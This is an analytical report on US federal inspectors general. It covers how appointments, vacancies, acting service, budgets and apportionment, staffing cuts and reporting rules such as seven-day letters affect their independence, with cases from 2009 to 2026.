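In October 2026, Mark Greenblatt (2026), a former Interior Department inspector general whom Trump had dismissed, drew attention to a news report that employees in Mason's office had accused her of "watering down" findings. Mason says that she passes the Secretary's concerns to her staff but makes the final decisions herself, and that the work is "not about 'gotcha'". Some of the accusations rely on anonymous employees, but the evidence is firmer for the changes to the alerts and the briefings because Mason confirmed both. The loss of early briefings matters most for dual reporting, since Congress no longer learns about a report in advance, as the department still does.

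At the Labor Department, D'Esposito dismissed the career official leading an inquiry into alleged misconduct by the then Secretary, two people told NOTUS. D'Esposito's office did not respond to the outlet's questions.

The administration's defenders see closer ties between inspectors general and agency heads as a correction. Brian Harrison, acting inspector general at Housing and Urban Development, told staff that Congress had meant inspectors general to be "the strong right arm of the secretary" and that their independence should "lessen friction, not increase friction". A White House spokesperson said the President was restoring integrity and called the nominees highly qualified. Harrison has a point about needless friction, which can make it harder for an auditor to get information. But even a politely delivered finding that a program is failing will cause friction, and the IG Act protects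 inspectors general's independence so that they can still report it.

A politically appointed inspector general can still contradict the administration. Trump nominated Platte Moring as the Pentagon's inspector general, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth endorsed the choice. In September 2026, Moring and two colleagues published a report on the war with Iran. It found "strategic inventory shortfalls" in munitions, which Hegseth had denied, and put the cost of the war at $33.4 billion through June 29. Trump called the claim about munitions "mostly fake news".

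According to Goldsmith (2026) in *Inspectors General Live!*, Moring published because Congress required it. A statute calls for quarterly reports on overseas military operations that last more than 60 days. When Trump wanted the reports on Afghanistan stopped in 2019, the acting inspector general, Glenn Fine, told Pentagon officials that the law obliged him to write them, and he continued. Under such a specific duty, the inspector general doesn't decide whether to publish, so it is harder for the agency head to treat publication as disloyal. At Veterans Affairs, by contrast, the alerts and early briefings were customs that Mason could end.

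### Leaning too far toward Congress

An inspector general can also fail by becoming an investigator for one party in Congress. The office might accept that party's framing of a question, share drafts with the party's staff or time reports to suit its hearings. Even if every fact in such a report is correct, the office's choice of what to examine makes it biased.

The IRS provides a disputed example. In 2013 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the IRS had singled out groups applying for tax-exempt status because their names included terms such as "Tea Party". The finding caused a scandal. Democrats complained that the audit left out similar treatment of left-leaning groups, and the office said that Republican congressional staff had asked it to concentrate on Tea Party organizations. In 2017 a second audit by the same office showed that the IRS had also used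 terms such as "Progressive" to select applications. The first audit was not false, but readers had to wait four years for information they needed to interpret it.

Inspectors general routinely take requests from Congress, so a request alone does not make an office partisan. The risk of partisanship grows when an office treats similar requests from the two parties differently. Agency officials who expect a hostile and selective report will also volunteer less information, which will weaken future audits.

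### Signs of which principal is winning

Observers can watch what an office does, but they cannot measure its independence directly. GAO once called independence largely "a state of mind of the auditor", in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

| What to check | Signs of control by the agency head | Signs of partisanship toward Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Many reviews of states and contractors, few of the agency's leaders | Many reviews that one party requested, few for the other |
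| Drafts | Awkward sections disappear after the agency sees them | Conclusions go further than the evidence |
| Timing | Reports appear after the agency has made its decision | Drafts leak just before hearings or votes |
| Briefings | Committees learn of findings only on publication | One party's staff learn of findings first |
| Refused records | The office keeps quiet about refusals | The office condemns refusals without giving the agency's reasons |
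| Public statements | Joint announcements with the agency and praise for its leaders | Language that matches one party's messages |

Any single sign can mislead. An editor may cut a section because the evidence was thin, and an agency may accept every recommendation because they were all sensible. The number of reports is especially hard to interpret. According to Partnership for Public Service figures cited by NOTUS, cabinet departments' inspectors general issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in the average comparable period from 2020 to 2024. Their offices had also lost nearly a fifth of their staff, which could explain most of the fall in audits even if the inspectors general's attitudes had not changed.

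Observers can learn more by comparing drafts with final reports, although outsiders seldom see the drafts. They can also compare how quickly an office reports under Presidents of different parties. If it reports the same kind of failure promptly under one party and slowly under the other, with similar staff and access to records, workload is unlikely to be the reason for the delay.

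## Appointing an inspector general and filling a vacancy

Officials can most easily get a compliant inspector general when they fill the post. The President nominates candidates for 35 of the 70 statutory posts, subject to a Senate vote, and the head or board of the audited body fills the other 35. By law, both must choose "without regard to political affiliation" and look for integrity and proven skill in a relevant field, such as accounting, auditing, investigative work, law or public administration.

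This test is loose enough that a lawyer who has never worked on an audit can pass it, as can a politician with experience in public administration. Congress also required the Central Intelligence Agency's inspector general to have prior experience in foreign intelligence.

### Distance and politics

The main argument for presidential appointment is that the president is further removed from the audited agency than its head is. According to the Congressional Research Service, Gary Kepplinger, then GAO's general counsel, told Congress in 2009 that an inspector general is more independent the further the appointing official is from the audited body. An agency head has an obvious interest in appointing a lenient auditor.

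The President who nominates an inspector general also chose the agency head and shares the embarrassment when the agency fails. The agency head may have a say in the nomination as well. In a survey for GAO's *Inspectors General* (2018), one inspector general objected that the agency head interviewed candidates before the White House chose a nominee, and suggested a courtesy meeting afterward instead.

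Critics of presidential appointment say that it can turn a professional job into a political one. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2002) reports that inspectors general appointed by the president and those appointed by their agencies gave clearly different answers when asked about converting agency-appointed posts to presidential ones. Each group may have been defending the way its own members were appointed.

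Congress has repeatedly made inspectors general presidential appointees to give them more distance from agency heads. It made this change for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 1993, the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Reconnaissance Office in 2014, and the Federal Communications Commission in 2018.

Vacancies often last longer when the Senate must confirm the inspector general. In the ten years that GAO studied, the NSA had one vacancy before Senate confirmation was required, and it lasted less than a year. The first vacancy after the change began in June 2016, and the Senate did not confirm a successor until December 2017. The post fell vacant again in late 2022 and was still empty in August 2025.

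### The candidate panel and open-ended terms

CIGIE, the council of inspectors general, must recommend candidates for vacant inspector general posts. Its Candidate Recommendations Panel collects résumés and approaches people it thinks would do the job well. Under President Obama, the panel sent the strongest résumés to the White House personnel office. During President Trump's first term, it also interviewed candidates, partly to find out whether they understood that the job is nonpartisan. The panel can make good candidates easier to find, but neither the President nor an agency head has to follow its recommendations.

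Only two of the 70 posts have fixed terms, and the other inspectors general serve indefinitely. The Postal Service's inspector general serves a seven-year term and can be reappointed without limit, while the Capitol Police's serves a five-year term and is limited to three terms.

There are good practical reasons to appoint an inspector general without a fixed term. A fixed term creates a vacancy on a schedule, and an inspector general who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. An open-ended appointment also lets one person serve under Presidents of both parties, as Michael Horowitz did at the Justice Department from 2012 to 2025. But it doesn't guarantee the inspector general any time in office, so job security depends on the rules for removal.

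### Who takes over

Since 2022 the IG Act has had its own succession rules for establishment inspectors general. The inspector general names a "first assistant" in writing, and that person takes over automatically when the post becomes vacant. If nobody has been named, the principal deputy takes over. The President may choose someone else, but that person must have served in an OIG for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy and meet certain other qualifications. The President must also give Congress 30 days' written notice.

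Suppose a department's inspector general resigns on June 1, 2027. The first assistant takes over that day, but the President would prefer one of two other people:

- **Ana** joined the office as a senior audit manager on February 1. She has 120 days of service in the year before the vacancy, so she passes the service test. If the President notifies Congress on June 1, she can take over on July 1.
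- **Ben** was the Secretary's chief of staff until he moved to the office on April 15. He has only 47 days and does not qualify. Ten years as an OIG investigator earlier in his career would not help him, and neither would staying in the office longer, because the count stops on the day of the vacancy.

The rule would have excluded the pipeline regulator whom the White House put in charge of the Transportation Department's OIG in 2020. It is less effective against an administration that plans ahead, which could place an ally in the office a few months before an expected vacancy. Ana, for example, would pass the service test even if she had come straight from a political campaign.

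*Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) recounts a dispute over a similar placement at the Interior Department. Representative Jared Huffman said in August 2026 that Dennis Kirk was already working in the department's OIG before the White House formally nominated him to lead it. The office would not say who authorized the placement or whether it had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Kirk could not have used that time to qualify as acting inspector general, because the post had been vacant since January 2025. But a future nominee working in the office may learn about open investigations before the Senate considers the nomination.

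These rules do not cover the agency-appointed posts in the same way. GAO found in 2018 that those agencies made acting appointments under their own laws and policies.

### Time limits on acting service

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits how long an acting inspector general may serve in a post filled by presidential appointment. The usual limit is 210 days from the start of the vacancy, or 300 days if the post is vacant around the inauguration of a new President. An acting official may also serve while a first or second nomination is pending, and for up to 210 days after one fails.

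The Education Department broke this limit. Its 300 days ran out in November 2025, but Mark Priebe served as acting inspector general from December 7, 2025, to April 7, 2026, according to GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*. He then led the office without the title for about a month. On May 11 the White House nominated Heidi Semann for the permanent post, which legally allowed Priebe to become acting inspector general again the next day.

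The time limit on acting inspectors general has a weakness. The Vacancies Act exempts inspectors general from its restriction on using an office's powers after the deadline, so an official can keep doing the job under another title. At the Commerce Department, GAO found a violation because Duane Townsend had signed a December 2025 memorandum as acting inspector general. By September 2026 nobody there was using the title. The limit may embarrass a President who does not nominate anyone, but it does not force a nomination. Since 2022 the President has also had to report to Congress when a post stays vacant for an extended period without a nominee.

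### GAO's study of vacancies

In 2016, Congress ordered GAO to study long vacancies. GAO examined the 64 active offices under the IG Act over fiscal years 2007 through 2016 and found that 53 had gone without a permanent inspector general at some point. Their total time vacant ranged from about two weeks to almost six years.

Twenty of the 32 presidential posts were vacant for more than a year in total, compared with 12 of the 32 agency-appointed posts. Agency heads could also be slow to fill vacancies. The US International Trade Commission went more than three years without a permanent inspector general. GAO had earlier concluded that the vacancy, along with a shortage of money and staff, contributed significantly to weak oversight there.

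GAO also ran online surveys in August and September 2017 to find out whether acting leadership affected the offices' work and independence.

| Group | Whom GAO surveyed | Responses | Views on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent inspectors general | All 52 in office in August 2017 | 50 | 13 said an acting official is inherently less independent and 30 disagreed; 30 said one appears less independent and 13 disagreed |
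| Acting inspectors general | 9 who had served for more than a year | 9 | 1 said acting service threatened independence; 8 said it did not |
| OIG employees | Random sample of 185 from offices with long-serving acting heads | 133 | An estimated 16% said an acting official is inherently less independent; 52% disagreed |

Most permanent inspectors general thought that having an acting inspector general damaged the appearance of independence more than independence itself. Appearance still matters because an agency can more easily dismiss a critical report when Congress doubts the person who signed it.

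The acting officials and their employees disagreed more about how the vacancy affected the work. All nine acting inspectors general said it had no effect on issuing high-visibility or high-risk reports, but almost a quarter of employees thought it had a negative effect. An estimated 36% of employees said the vacancy hurt morale, and many said it delayed decisions about strategy, promotions and hiring.

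The survey is more useful as evidence of what people inside the offices believed than of what acting officials did, because those officials were judging their own conduct and GAO did not compare their reports with those of permanent inspectors general.

### The State Department's vacancy

The longest continuous vacancy in GAO's study was at the State Department, which had no permanent inspector general for five years and 258 days, from January 16, 2008, to September 30, 2013. The vacancy covered the last year of George W. Bush's presidency and all of Obama's first term.

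Almost all of the delay came before Obama nominated a candidate on June 27, 2013. The Senate confirmed the nominee on September 17, less than three months later. When the vacancy reached 1,484 days, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) pointed out that the department had been taking over the management of private security contractors in war zones. An acting inspector general could review that work, but would have found it harder to plan several years ahead without knowing when a successor would arrive.

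In May 2012, *Testimony of POGO's Jake Wiens on "Where Are All the Watchdogs?"* reported that the Labor Department's inspector general post had been vacant for 1,032 days and, like State's, had no nominee.

The Senate can also cause delay. Obama nominated the Interior Department's acting inspector general for the permanent job in June 2015. A committee held a hearing that October, but the full Senate never voted, and the nomination went back to the President in January 2017. The acting official had been a candidate for 19 months. By the end of September 2017, the Interior vacancy had lasted 15 days longer than the State Department's.

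### Vacancies in 2025 and 2026

At the end of September 2017, 12 of the 64 IG Act offices lacked a permanent inspector general. In mid-August 2025, 36 inspector general posts were vacant across the government. The President was responsible for filling 28 of them, and agency heads for the other eight. President Trump's dismissals in January 2025 account for many of these vacancies, but not all. The archived official list *Inspector General Vacancies* shows that the Treasury Department's post had already been vacant for 537 days in December 2020. By August 2025, it had been vacant for more than six years.

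By then, Trump had nominated candidates for eight of the 28 presidential vacancies. Some had partisan careers. Thomas March Bell, the nominee for Health and Human Services, was general counsel for House Republicans, and John Walk, the nominee for Agriculture, had worked in the White House Counsel's Office during Trump's first term. But Jeremy Ellis, the nominee for Housing and Urban Development, appeared to have spent much of his career in inspectors general's offices, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Inspectors General Tracker* (2025), which is sharply critical of the administration.

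The August 2025 count is out of date because several nominees have since taken office. But vacancies remained high in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service attributed at least partly to slow nominations and Senate action.

The pace quickened in November 2026, when Senate committees took up nominees for several agencies within two days, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January. The White House had sent six nominations, for Interior, Education, NASA, the General Services Administration, State, and Housing and Urban Development. Greenblatt, the former Interior inspector general, wrote in his newsletter that he had never seen such nominations move through committees so quickly, according to Bureaucracy Times. Filling the posts ends the uncertainty of acting leadership, but rushed hearings give senators less time to examine nominees' independence.

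### Do acting inspectors general hold back?

An acting inspector general who wants the permanent job needs the approval of the President or the agency head, and may lose it by issuing a damaging report. POGO's director, Danielle Brian, made this argument to senators in 2015, saying in *Testimony of Danielle Brian* that it was "no coincidence" that the press had questioned the independence of so many long-serving acting inspectors general, especially those "auditioning" for the permanent role. One permanent inspector general told GAO that agency leaders understand this incentive and can delay an appointment to keep more control.

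An acting inspector general who doesn't want the permanent job might still leave large changes to a successor. Peter Tyler of POGO told Federal News Network, in *Amid Trump vacancies, permanent inspectors general missing at cabinet-level agencies*, that permanent inspectors general are more willing to take an office in a new direction.

Defenders reply that acting officials have the same legal powers as permanent ones and must meet the same professional standards. Many are career deputies who know the agency well and have spent years defending the office's independence. They may even be more independent than an outsider with political ambitions. One employee told GAO that an office got more done under an acting head who did not want a further political appointment.

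Two of the acting inspectors general who told GAO that their independence was safe explained that they had publicly ruled themselves out for the permanent job or turned it down. Their answers suggest that an acting inspector general can be independent, and that the danger comes from seeking the permanent job.

To test these explanations, researchers would need to compare acting officials who sought the permanent post with those who had ruled it out, preferably in the same offices and with similar staffing. If ambition is the problem, those seeking the post should open fewer reviews of senior leaders, take longer to publish critical reports and soften more findings between draft and publication. If uncertainty is the problem, both groups should avoid long-term changes but report equally bluntly. If the defenders are right, neither group should differ much from permanent inspectors general.

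René Rocque, who had complained about withheld records, seems to have lost the post as the Education Department's acting inspector general over a report on the department's layoffs (Newhouse, 2026, *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*). Trump later withdrew Semann's nomination and chose Priebe, who had defended the 2025 dismissals of inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Trump's new Education IG nominee continues dizzying run of leadership changes*). These events give other acting officials a reason to be careful. But the office still published its critical report on the layoffs in June 2026, while Priebe was in charge and three months before his nomination. Without the earlier drafts, we can't tell whether the findings changed after Rocque left.

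## Securing a separate budget and enough staff

An inspector general can do little without auditors and investigators, and the agency head and the President both help decide how many the office can afford. The IG Act lets them propose less money than the inspector general requests, but the President must show Congress the original request.

### From the first estimate to the President's budget

The Congressional Research Service describes three steps for offices in the executive branch:

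1. The inspector general sends the agency head an estimate for the coming fiscal year, with a total, an amount for training and an amount to support CIGIE.
2. The agency head sends the President a request for the office, along with any comments the inspector general has about it.
3. The President sends Congress a budget that includes the inspector general's original estimate, the President's own figure and the amount for training. It must also include any comment from the inspector general that the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work.

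For fiscal year 2027, the Treasury Office of Inspector General listed the required figures as a total of $43.55 million, with $500,000 for training and $174,200 for CIGIE.

The rule can expose large cuts. The Postal Service's inspector general asked for $280.4 million for 2027, and the President's budget proposed $241.5 million, 13.9% less, according to Postal Times' *USPS OIG FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The Transportation Department's office warned, using the statute's phrase, that a 13% cut would "substantially inhibit" its ability to carry out its mission, as Piper reports in *Weakening the watchdogs*.

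But the rule works only if the White House follows it. In August 2018, *Undermining Independent Oversight*, a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, questioned whether the President was consistently meeting the disclosure requirements. The staff had a political interest in the answer, but anyone can check the claim against the published budget. The Congressional Research Service adds that inspectors general may not all interpret the rule the same way.

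Even full compliance leaves gaps. In a hypothetical example, an inspector general thinks the office needs $54 million next year, but the agency's budget director says informally that any request above $50 million is hopeless.

| Stage | Amount | What Congress can see |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector general's private view of what the office needs | $54 million | Nothing, unless someone asks |
| Estimate sent to the agency head | $50 million | The full figure, in the President's budget |
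| Agency head's request to the President | $46 million | Possibly nothing, because the President's budget need not show this figure |
| President's budget | $42 million | The full figure, with any comment from the inspector general |
| Appropriation | $47 million | The full figure, which Congress itself chose |
| Actual spending after a hiring freeze | $41 million | The shortfall, but perhaps not until months later |

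Congress can see that the President proposed $8 million less than the inspector general requested, and it restores $5 million. It may not know that the agency head and the White House each made $4 million of that cut. It cannot see another $4 million that the inspector general gave up before writing anything down, and it has little warning that the office will leave $6 million unspent.

### What a separate account protects

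Once Congress puts money in an establishment office's separate account, the agency head cannot spend it on something else without following formal procedures for moving funds, which usually involve the appropriations committees.

DFE offices are more exposed to cuts by their agency's head because Congress funds them through the agency's account. For example, a small commission might receive $100 million and plan to spend $3 million of it on its inspector general. If the commission overspends and runs short in July, its chair can more easily take $500,000 from the inspector general's office, which might have been about to examine the overspending. The appropriations committees can reduce this risk by specifying the inspector general's share and requiring notice before anyone moves it.

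The Comptroller General must send the budget estimate of GAO's own inspector general to Congress unchanged, but the office's money still comes out of GAO's account.

A separate account keeps an inspector general's budget out of the agency head's control, but it does not require Congress to provide enough money or the White House to release it.

### OMB's closure of CIGIE in 2025

CIGIE's funding looked safer on paper than that of the inspectors general it serves. The council trains their staff, hosts websites for many of them and handles complaints about their conduct. According to CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, its 2026 budget was $22.5 million, of which it requested only $1.85 million directly from Congress. The rest came from tuition and from contributions by 72 offices of inspector general. The offices pay a year ahead into a fund that never expires, so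 a government shutdown should not interrupt the council's work.

However, an executive agency cannot spend money it already holds until OMB "apportions" it, or releases it for a particular period or purpose. Congress created this step to stop agencies from running out of money before the end of the year. An official who spends more than OMB has released faces discipline and possibly criminal penalties, so CIGIE could not simply ignore a refusal.

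On September 26, 2025, OMB staff told CIGIE that OMB had made a "policy decision" not to release any money for the fiscal year that began on October 1. CIGIE, which had 34 permanent staff positions, furloughed its employees and stopped operating on October 1, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by three oversight groups. CIGIE's fund held about $28 million, so the 43-day government shutdown that started the same day was not the cause.

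The public first noticed that websites had gone offline, including Oversight.gov, which holds more than 34,000 inspector general reports. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) reports that CIGIE also hosted the sites of 28 offices, and that at least 15 sites with whistleblower hotlines went offline. Defense One (2025) found the same notice on the inspector general sites for Justice, Agriculture, Education, Interior and Veterans Affairs: "Due to a lack of apportionment of funds, this website is currently unavailable."

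Many offices put up temporary web pages to take complaints. The National Science Foundation's office told a senator that it could not publish audits without its website, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Trump's "Grim Reaper" Cuts off Avenues for Whistleblowers to Report Wrongdoing*. CIGIE's training programs and its Integrity Committee also stopped work.

An OMB spokesman said that inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public", but OMB staff told two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, that the decision might be part of a review of CIGIE's activities. Collins and Grassley (2025) replied that OMB could review the council while it kept working. They were right, and the closure was an especially poor response to alleged corruption because it shut down the committee that investigates such allegations.

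OMB partly relented on November 18, after almost seven weeks. Its apportionment released $4.3 million to last through January 30, 2026, and postponed the other $23.3 million to the next fiscal year (OMB, 2025). A later revision added $3.1 million for the second quarter and still postponed $22.1 million, according to OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*. CIGIE normally carries some money forward because its members pay in advance. But OMB had customarily released at least $18 million at the start of the year, according to the complaint.

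OMB's action was probably unlawful. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that the President may ask Congress to cancel funding and withhold it for 45 days of continuous session while Congress decides. OMB, however, described its action as its own policy decision. When OMB withheld about $214 million in military aid for Ukraine in 2019, GAO concluded that the law does not permit withholding for a policy reason. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists the oversight groups' lawsuit as ongoing, and even if the groups win, the ruling will come long after the closure.

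OMB also apportions money for individual inspectors general, so it could use the same method against one of them, even one with a separate account.

### Losing staff without losing money

An office can shrink even when its funding grows. Funding for the Energy Department's inspector general rose from $86 million in 2025 to $90 million in 2026, but full-time-equivalent staff fell from 355 to 272, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Piper found that Congress had not let average funding for Cabinet departments' inspector general offices fall since fiscal year 2024. Their average staff still fell by 10% in the first year of President Trump's second term. The administration doesn't need a vote in Congress to lay people off, pay them to leave or decline to fill empty posts.

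For 2027, the President proposed cutting these offices' budgets by an average of 12% from 2024 levels. The cuts ranged from 2% at Health and Human Services to 28% at Interior and Justice. Piper points out that the five offices facing the steepest combined cuts in money and staff had no permanent inspector general and no nominee. The White House may have singled them out, or they may have lacked a leader with enough standing to argue for them.

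The most detailed study of what happened next is the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (July 2026, revised August 2026), by Jaron León and Chris Piper. It uses federal personnel data and the semiannual reports of inspectors general in Cabinet departments. By May 31, 2026, the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, a level the administration had not expected to reach until the end of fiscal year 2027.

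In the same study, the Partnership found that output from October 2025 through March 2026 was 15% lower for audits and 25% lower for investigative reports than the average for 2020 to 2024. Eleven departments published fewer audits and two published more. The Education Department had the largest fall in audits, at 66%.

The staffing figures suggest one cause. The three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

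| Office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

This is what one would expect if staff losses reduced output, because inspectors general can choose to open fewer investigations when they are short-staffed. But reports fell about twice as fast as staff numbers in these three offices, so other causes may also have contributed. The President had dismissed 11 of the 13 Cabinet inspectors general, and some of their successors had different priorities. The 43-day shutdown also covered almost a quarter of the six months León and Piper counted, and any office that furloughed its auditors would have published less even if it had lost no staff.

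León and Piper write only that these disruptions "may be driving" the decline. Their study shows that the offices shrank and published less, but not how much of the decline was due to staffing, leadership or the shutdown. They also count a review of one building the same as a review of a whole department. The full effect of the staff losses may not have appeared yet, since an audit can take more than a year and larger teams probably began some of the reports they counted.

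### Would a protected budget help?

A budget floor would set a legal minimum for an office's funding, either as a fixed sum or as a share of the agency's spending. It would help most in a small office funded from its agency's account, where losing two or three auditors can end a whole area of work.

A minimum budget set as a percentage of the agency's budget falls when the agency's budget is cut. If the minimum is 0.5% of an $8 billion budget, the inspector general gets at least $40 million. If the agency's budget is halved, the minimum drops to $20 million, although closing programs and dismissing experienced staff may create more for auditors to examine. A fixed sum avoids that problem but loses value as pay and prices rise. Neither kind of minimum would make OMB release the money or let the office fill its vacancies.

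Inspectors general could also send their budget estimates directly to Congress, as GAO's inspector general in effect does already. Congress would get the original figure even if the White House left it out of the budget. This would add little where the White House already follows the disclosure rule, and an inspector general might still trim the request to avoid a quarrel with the agency head. But it would cost almost nothing, and Congress could still refuse the request.

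Multi-year money helps protect an office from shutdowns and sudden cuts. Congress lets the VA's inspector general carry up to 10% of its appropriation into a second year, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *2027 Congressional Submission* (2026). The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, or TIGTA, relied on a larger reserve from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Without that reserve, the office said, the proposed 2027 budget would force deep cuts to its audit staff, which it estimated would lower its oversight activity by 35%. Multi-year money can still be blocked, however, as when OMB stopped CIGIE's funding even though it had no expiry date.

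The main objection to protecting inspectors general's budgets is that some inspectors general also spend public money badly. Congress cannot dismiss an inspector general, so the annual budget is one of its few ways to discipline a wasteful or partisan office. A generous minimum budget or several years of guaranteed funding would weaken that control. It could also keep an office the same size after its workload had fallen.

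The objection is much weaker against measures that restrict only the executive branch. Congress could require OMB to release inspectors general's appropriations automatically at the start of each year, unless Congress agrees to a delay. There is a precedent, since OMB already apportions money from stopgap funding laws automatically. Congress could also require an explanation whenever an office's staff falls well below the number its appropriation would support. Under both measures, Congress could still cut the budget of an office it considered wasteful, but only by a public vote.

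## Sending findings to Congress through semiannual reports and seven-day letters

Inspectors general send some findings to Congress through the agency head, who must pass them on unaltered, and send others straight to committees or post them on a public website. The route determines how soon Congress learns of a problem and whether the official responsible for it can delay that.

### The channels and their deadlines

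| Channel | What prompts it | Who sends it to Congress | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiannual report | The end of March and of September | The agency head, who may add comments | The inspector general delivers it by April 30 or October 31; the head then has 30 days |
| Seven-day letter | A "particularly serious or flagrant" problem | The agency head, who may add comments | The inspector general reports immediately; the head then has seven calendar days |
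| Recommendation | A review that calls for a correction | The inspector general | Online within three days of the final version reaching the agency head |
| Management challenges | The agency's annual financial report | The agency head, who may add comments | The inspector general delivers the list 30 days before the report |
| Direct contact | The inspector general's judgment or a committee's request | The inspector general | None |

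The semiannual report is the routine channel. The U.S. Code's *Title 5* sets out its contents, which include:

- significant problems and the recommendations that go with them;
- older recommendations that the agency has not carried out, with the savings it could make;
- every audit, inspection and evaluation from the period, with the amount of spending the auditors question;
- proven misconduct by senior employees, and retaliation against whistleblowers;
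- the agency's attempts to interfere with the office, including budget restrictions and delays in access to records.

The agency head attaches to the semiannual report a separate account of what the agency decided and did about the findings. A 1994 law gives the agency six months from an audit report to decide how to respond and 12 months to finish the work. If it misses the second deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every semiannual report until the work is done, and the embarrassment of being listed is the only penalty.

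Congressional staff told GAO in the late 1990s that they used the reports to prepare for hearings and were content to get them twice a year, but wanted more about each agency's systemic problems. In a separate survey, however, 35 of 56 inspectors general told GAO that they would prefer to report once a year.

The list of management challenges covers the systemic problems more directly. In 1997 congressional leaders asked inspectors general to name the ten most serious management problems at their agencies, and a 2000 law made the list a permanent requirement for most executive agencies. For fiscal year 2010, inspectors general appointed by the President reported 203 challenges to GAO, almost half of them about their agencies' core missions. NASA's inspector general, for example, listed the effects of major changes in the direction of the space program. The list helps a committee plan its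 year, but it comes too late and covers too much to work as an urgent warning.

An inspector general must send any document recommending a correction directly to the congressional committees responsible for the agency, as well as to the agency head. The office must post the document online within three days of submitting the final version. This posting rule also covers audits, inspections and evaluations. It does not allow the office to publish classified or otherwise protected information, and it does not apply to most of the seven offices outside the IG Act.

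The three days start only when the report is final, so the rule does not limit how long a report can remain a draft. Congress added a partial safeguard by requiring the semiannual report to describe any audit, inspection or evaluation that the office closed without telling the public. But because that requirement covers whole reviews, it would not reveal that an inspector general had cut a section from a published report, as Cheryl Mason did at Veterans Affairs.

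Inspectors general can also call or brief a committee, or testify before it, at any time. These contacts are often the quickest way to warn Congress, but many depend only on custom. A newer rule requires the acting official to send Congress information on the office's open work within 15 days after an inspector general is removed, transferred or put on leave, so that members can see whether an investigation is later dropped.

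### A problem found on October 1

Suppose an auditor discovers on October 1, 2026, that an agency has been paying a contractor for work it never did. October 1 is the first day of a six-month reporting period, which makes the semiannual report as slow as it can be:

1. The period ends on March 31, 2027.
2. The inspector general must deliver the report to the agency head by April 30.
3. The agency head must send it to Congress by May 30, 241 days after the discovery.
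4. The agency head has another 60 days, until July 29, to make copies available to the public on request.

If the auditor had found the problem one day earlier, on September 30, it would have gone in the previous report and reached Congress by November 30, 61 days later. The extra six-month delay is due entirely to the reporting schedule.

If the inspector general reported the problem in a seven-day letter on October 1, the agency head would have to tell Congress by October 8. If the office instead sent the agency a final audit report on February 1, the report would have to be online by February 4. The management challenges list might include the problem this year or not until the next. For an agency that publishes its financial report on November 16, the list is due on October 17, so the inspector general would have about two weeks from October 1 to decide whether one bad contract points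 to a wider failure.

These are all deadlines, so the inspector general can call a committee as early as October 1. But an allegation that auditors have known about for only a few hours may turn out to be wrong.

### How often inspectors general send seven-day letters

Inspectors general rarely send seven-day letters. A survey by their own council in 1986, updated in 1989, counted ten letters from seven inspectors general. GAO then found none between January 1990 and April 1998. Its next survey, covering fiscal years 2008 through 2010, found that one of 62 inspectors general had sent one. The surveys leave out almost ten years between 1998 and 2007 and everything after 2010, so they do not give a full total, but they cover enough years to show that the letters are rare.

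The only seven-day letter in the last survey concerned a settlement between an agency and one of its grantees. The inspector general thought the terms were wrong and reported this to the agency's acting head on May 6, 2009. The acting head sent the report to the chairs of many committees on May 12, a day before the deadline. GAO did not name the agency, but the dates match a dispute at the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs AmeriCorps. Its inspector general, Gerald Walpin, had objected to a settlement with a charity founded by the mayor of Sacramento. President Obama moved to dismiss Walpin the following month. The White House gave other reasons, including Walpin's behavior at a board meeting, but the sequence of events was unlikely to encourage other inspectors general to send seven-day letters.

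A 2019 letter from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is much better documented. Members of Congress had asked the inspector general to find out how the EPA's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson, got an advance copy of a scientist's testimony to a House committee. *Despite Requirements of Inspector General Act, Chief of Staff Refuses to Provide* (Sheehan, 2019) recounts that Jackson confirmed having had the testimony but would not say who supplied it. Charles Sheehan, the acting inspector general, took the matter to Jackson's supervisor. Jackson replied, "I am not going to involve others or point fingers", and added, "Welcome to Washington."

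Jackson was also resisting a separate investigation. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Seven Day Letter* (2019), Jackson had cut short an interview in July and refused to do another without knowing the subject in advance. Jackson later offered to answer written questions, but the investigators did not accept this as a substitute.

On October 24, Sheehan emailed EPA Administrator Andrew Wheeler a complete draft of a seven-day letter and gave Jackson until October 28 to cooperate. Nobody at the agency replied. Sheehan signed the letter on October 29, calling the refusals "open defiance", and Wheeler sent it to the committees on November 5, the last day allowed.

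Wheeler made full use of the right to comment. The agency's replies, which EPA posted online, include Wheeler's letter to the committees, legal opinions from the general counsel and Jackson's version of events. The general counsel argued that when an inspector general seeks information on behalf of Congress, the agency has the final say over what to release. Sheehan answered that the inspector general's office had chosen to do the review on its own initiative, and that the agency had raised no such objection in the two years since learning of it.

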